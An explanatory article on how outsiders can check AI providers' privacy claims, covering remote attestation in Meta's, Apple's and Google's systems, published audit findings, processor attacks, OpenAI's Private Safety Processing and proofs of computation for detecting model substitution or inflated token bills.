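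Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes how WhatsApp uses enclaves on AMD processors for AI features such as summarising unread messages. Slightly simplified, the process in the October 2026 version of the document works like this:

1. Meta sends a hash of each new build of its software to Cloudflare, which signs the hash and adds it to a log that outsiders can query.
2. When a server starts, the processor measures the first software it loads into the enclave by computing a hash of it. That software checks the hash of the next layer before loading it, and so on up to the program that handles messages.
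3. The user's phone contacts the server and sends a random number.
4. Code in the enclave creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. It then asks the processor for a report containing the measurement and a hash that depends on the public key and the phone's random number. The processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
5. The phone checks the signature using AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks that the report matches its random number and the server's public key, and that Cloudflare has signed the hashes of the measured builds.
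6. If every check succeeds, the phone sets up an encrypted connection that only the enclave can read, and sends the request.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The hash of the public key stops an attacker from forwarding a genuine report from an honest server and substituting their own key.

Meta's other servers still carry the request and could store it, but only in encrypted form. No outsider can test the claim that a provider kept no copy. Remote attestation therefore replaces it with the claim that only a particular program could read the text, and an auditor can examine that program.

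### Reading the measured code

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does with prompts. If Meta published a build that saved every message, the attestation would still succeed. The auditor has to obtain the build, confirm that its hash is in the log, and trace the prompt through the code to everywhere it could go, including disks, network connections, logs, crash reports and caches.

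Meta says that the program that coordinates requests has no access to a database, and that the phone resends the conversation each time because the server doesn't store it. Meta also says that the program that runs the model keeps no prompt cache between requests. A researcher with the build can check these claims directly, while a customer of an ordinary API can only look for indirect signs, such as faster replies.

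Logs need particular care because engineers rely on them to fix faults. Apple left general-purpose logging and remote access out of its servers, so only logs and metrics in a predefined form can leave them. An auditor has to check that none of the permitted fields can carry text from a prompt. The servers also encrypt their data storage with random keys that they discard at every reboot, so a restart should make any data a bug left there unreadable.

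The measurement also has to cover everything that can change the program's behaviour. Trail of Bits, a security firm, examined Meta's system before launch and found that it loaded some settings after taking the measurement (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). A malicious employee could have used one of these settings to load extra code that copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts which characters the settings can contain and checks for dangerous settings.

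The auditors found a similar gap in the tables that list a machine's hardware for the operating system. An attacker who controlled the machine could have added fake devices to the tables and used them to read the enclave's memory, again without changing the measurement. The reports also lacked the phone's random number then, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its report and keys indefinitely to impersonate Meta's service.

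Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor.

An auditor can test for the same flaws without reading the server's code. The auditor sets up a fake server that gives the app an old report, a report for an unlisted build, or one that doesn't match the server's key. The app should refuse to send anything. If it sends the message anyway, the fake server can decrypt it, and the auditor's own recording refutes the provider's claim. This test is worth doing because the company that runs the server usually also writes the software that checks it.

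### What Apple, Google and Meta let outsiders see

All three companies use attested servers for AI features in their own consumer products. They differ in how much an outsider can check.

| System | What the company publishes | Who has examined it | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Hashes of all server code in a tamper-evident log, every production build, and some source code | Auditors and selected researchers before public release; anyone can inspect it now | Apple's chips and its certification of each server |
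| Google's Private AI Compute, as of November 2025 | Hashes of the server programs | A security firm that Google hired | Google's chips and its internal checks of attestation |
| Meta's Private Processing, as of October 2026 | Hashes in Cloudflare's log, and builds for "eligible researchers" | Two security firms that Meta hired | AMD's and Nvidia's chips, Cloudflare's log, and models and prompts that Meta keeps private |

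Apple's design gives outsiders the most ways to check it. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements appear in the public log, and researchers can run a simulated server on a Mac. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that auditors and some researchers had early access to these tools before Apple released them to everyone.

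But a published build may go uninspected, even though anyone can inspect it. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a build after logging it, so the build could handle requests for weeks before outsiders can read it. A researcher who then found code that saved prompts would have strong evidence of a broken promise, but the users' prompts would already have been saved.

Meta has more control over who examines its builds, because it decides which researchers are eligible. It also keeps its models and system prompts private, although it logs their hashes. A model can't open a network connection by itself, but the surrounding code may act on the model's output. Meta's system can generate web searches, for example, so an auditor would need to check whether a search query can carry private text out of the enclave.

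Meta hired two firms to examine its system in 2025. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, they listed 49 vulnerabilities, including 21 from the review that NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes. This total doesn't show whether Meta's system is safer than Apple's or Google's, because the reviews of the three systems differed in scope and effort.

In Google's system, the phone relied on Google to check the server's measurement. The phone held a public key, and one internal Google service used the matching private key only for servers whose attestation another internal service had checked and approved. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says future releases will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Until then, a user's phone could confirm that Google had approved the server but not which code the server was running.

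*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's review of Google's system. The review took 100 person-days and excluded the AMD enclave platform and the phone apps. The reviewers concluded that users had strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data if it decided to. Only Google, and auditors it gave internal access to, could verify whether the system had been compromised.

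Even those auditors depended on Google for some of their evidence. To check that a crashed program left no copy of its memory behind, Anderson and colleagues watched a shared screen while Google demonstrated a crash. They also had to rely on Google's assurance that the program's error messages would never contain private data. Google said its software removes everything except fixed text from log messages when handling user data.

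The difference between these designs would matter if a court ordered a company to keep users' text, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. Apple would have to add a new build to its public log before users' devices would send it data, unless Apple could subvert its own hardware. With Google's 2025 design, Google could have approved a modified server internally, and users' phones would have accepted it.

### Attacks on the processor

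Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs the report. Trail of Bits noted in April 2026 that researchers had recently published physical attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, which Meta uses, and on Intel's equivalents, SGX and TDX. Researchers have also shown that they can extract encryption keys from AMD processors that run older firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

AMD patches firmware flaws, and its processors sign reports with a key that depends on the firmware version. The phone can therefore reject a server running outdated firmware if the app checks the version correctly. Meta's app originally relied on the version stated in the report, so a compromised processor could have reported a false one. The app now checks AMD's certificate.

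The manufacturers don't promise to prevent some other attacks. Meta reports that AMD considers certain side-channel attacks, such as those based on memory access patterns, outside SEV-SNP's scope. SEV-SNP also doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks. Nvidia's H100 chips, which run Meta's models, don't encrypt their own memory or the links between chips. Meta argues that the chips' packaging and the speed of these connections make them hard to tap, and says that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

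Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable if the attacker is a remote hacker, but it is a much bigger gap if the question is whether the provider can be trusted, because the provider owns the machines and can physically tamper with them.

An attacker who extracts the signing key from one processor could also run a fake server anywhere and produce convincing reports for it. Meta has responded by publishing a list of the processors it authorises, so a key stolen from any other AMD chip should not be enough. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Apple also hides the user's identity from the system that chooses a server, so an attacker with one compromised machine can't steer a particular person's requests to it.

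All of these measures still require trusting the chip's designer, who, as Anderson and colleagues point out, could always build in a hidden way to extract data. In theory, a provider could avoid this risk by computing on encrypted prompts, or by splitting the work among several companies so that none of them sees the text. But so far these methods can handle only simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than such tasks.

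### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has taken a different approach with Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests while preserving zero data retention (ZDR). The system limits who can read the stored text but, from what OpenAI has said, doesn't prove which code handles that text.

When OpenAI announced the system on 19 August 2026, customers with ZDR were to hold the stored text themselves, and OpenAI was still developing an option to store it on its own servers under the customer's keys. If the automated checks find a risk, OpenAI's staff see an alert with a category and a severity but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal a decision.

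*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, reports that OpenAI began a phased release on 22 September. According to its summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, when a safety classifier refers an interaction or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The customer must keep them there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location.

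Customers can check part of this themselves. They can count the records in their storage and, if they log access to it, see when OpenAI reads one. They could also withdraw OpenAI's access to the keys and check that the system can no longer process old records.

These tests cover only the stored records. The prompt is readable on OpenAI's servers while the model answers it, and the customer's key does not protect any other copy a server makes during that time. Customers also can't check whether the alert that reaches OpenAI contains only a category and a severity.

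OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not public when OpenAI announced the system. Customers would need attestation reports from OpenAI and access to the code behind the measurements to verify the design. Neither the announcement nor Convective's summary of the guide mentions these. On that evidence, customers have to trust OpenAI about what happens outside their own storage.

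In August, industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia similarly said that the system is feasible but difficult to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report.

### What a proof of computation establishes

A proof of computation lets a server show that an output came from a particular calculation without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights. For hosted AI, researchers have mainly used these proofs to check which model answered and whether the provider charged for the right number of tokens.

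The second question arises because reasoning models produce long passages of hidden text before they answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* that OpenAI's o3 model produced about 25 hidden tokens for each visible one. At the price they list of $40 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer would cost 4 cents and the hidden reasoning about $1 more. A provider could overstate the number of hidden tokens, and the customer would receive the same answer.

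Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose an audit with four steps:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which is a hash that fixes the model without revealing it.
2. While answering a request, the server records the scores from which it selects each token. It sends the customer a commitment to these scores along with the reply.
3. An auditor who has posed as an ordinary customer reveals their identity and asks for a proof.
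4. The server recomputes the scores with the committed model at full precision and proves how far they are from the recorded ones.

Rounding causes small differences between the two sets of scores even when the provider is honest. For Llama 3 70B, the distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.1 at only 0.017% of steps when the provider was honest. That share rose to 1.7% when the server used cheaper, less precise arithmetic, and to 11% when it secretly used a much smaller model.

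Auditing a single request often fails to expose a dishonest provider. The test flagged at least 42% of requests answered by the smaller models, but as few as 1.3% of those answered with less precise arithmetic. Auditing many requests makes up for low detection rates, as sending many canaries does in a test for training. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of those, checking proofs for about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of at least one detection, even if the service answers billions.

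This makes the method practical, even though each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original reply. Recording the scores reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 0.3% to 1.0%. By comparison, Guo and colleagues put the overhead of running a model in an enclave on Nvidia's H100 chips at about 20%.

The results assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and cannot recognise the auditor. The researchers extrapolated their false-positive rate of below 1 in 100,000 from only a few thousand requests. The prototype produced its proofs in an Intel enclave, so a successful attack on that enclave could undermine them, although the paper presents the method as needing no trusted hardware.

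A proof shows that the provider used the model it committed to, so it would still succeed if the provider had committed to a weaker model than the one it advertised. The researchers didn't test inflated bills experimentally, but they prove that invented tokens amount to a form of model substitution, because the committed model would not have produced them. A model that reasons at needless length would pass, since it did generate every billed token.

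These proofs can't establish that the provider deleted the prompt. They show only that, leaving aside rounding, the reply is what the model's committed weights produce from that prompt. A server that also copies the prompt to a disk can produce the same proof. Remote attestation can help because it identifies the code that was able to read the prompt, and an auditor can check whether that code makes copies.

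IMMACULATE could even increase the amount of data a provider retains. Until the deadline for requesting an audit passes, the server has to keep about 1 KB of data for every token it generates, or about 10 MB for a 10,000-token reply. Someone with that data could reconstruct each token the model chose, so it amounts to a copy of the reply. A provider that promises zero data retention would have to disclose this as an exception or find a way to store the data where only the customer can read it.
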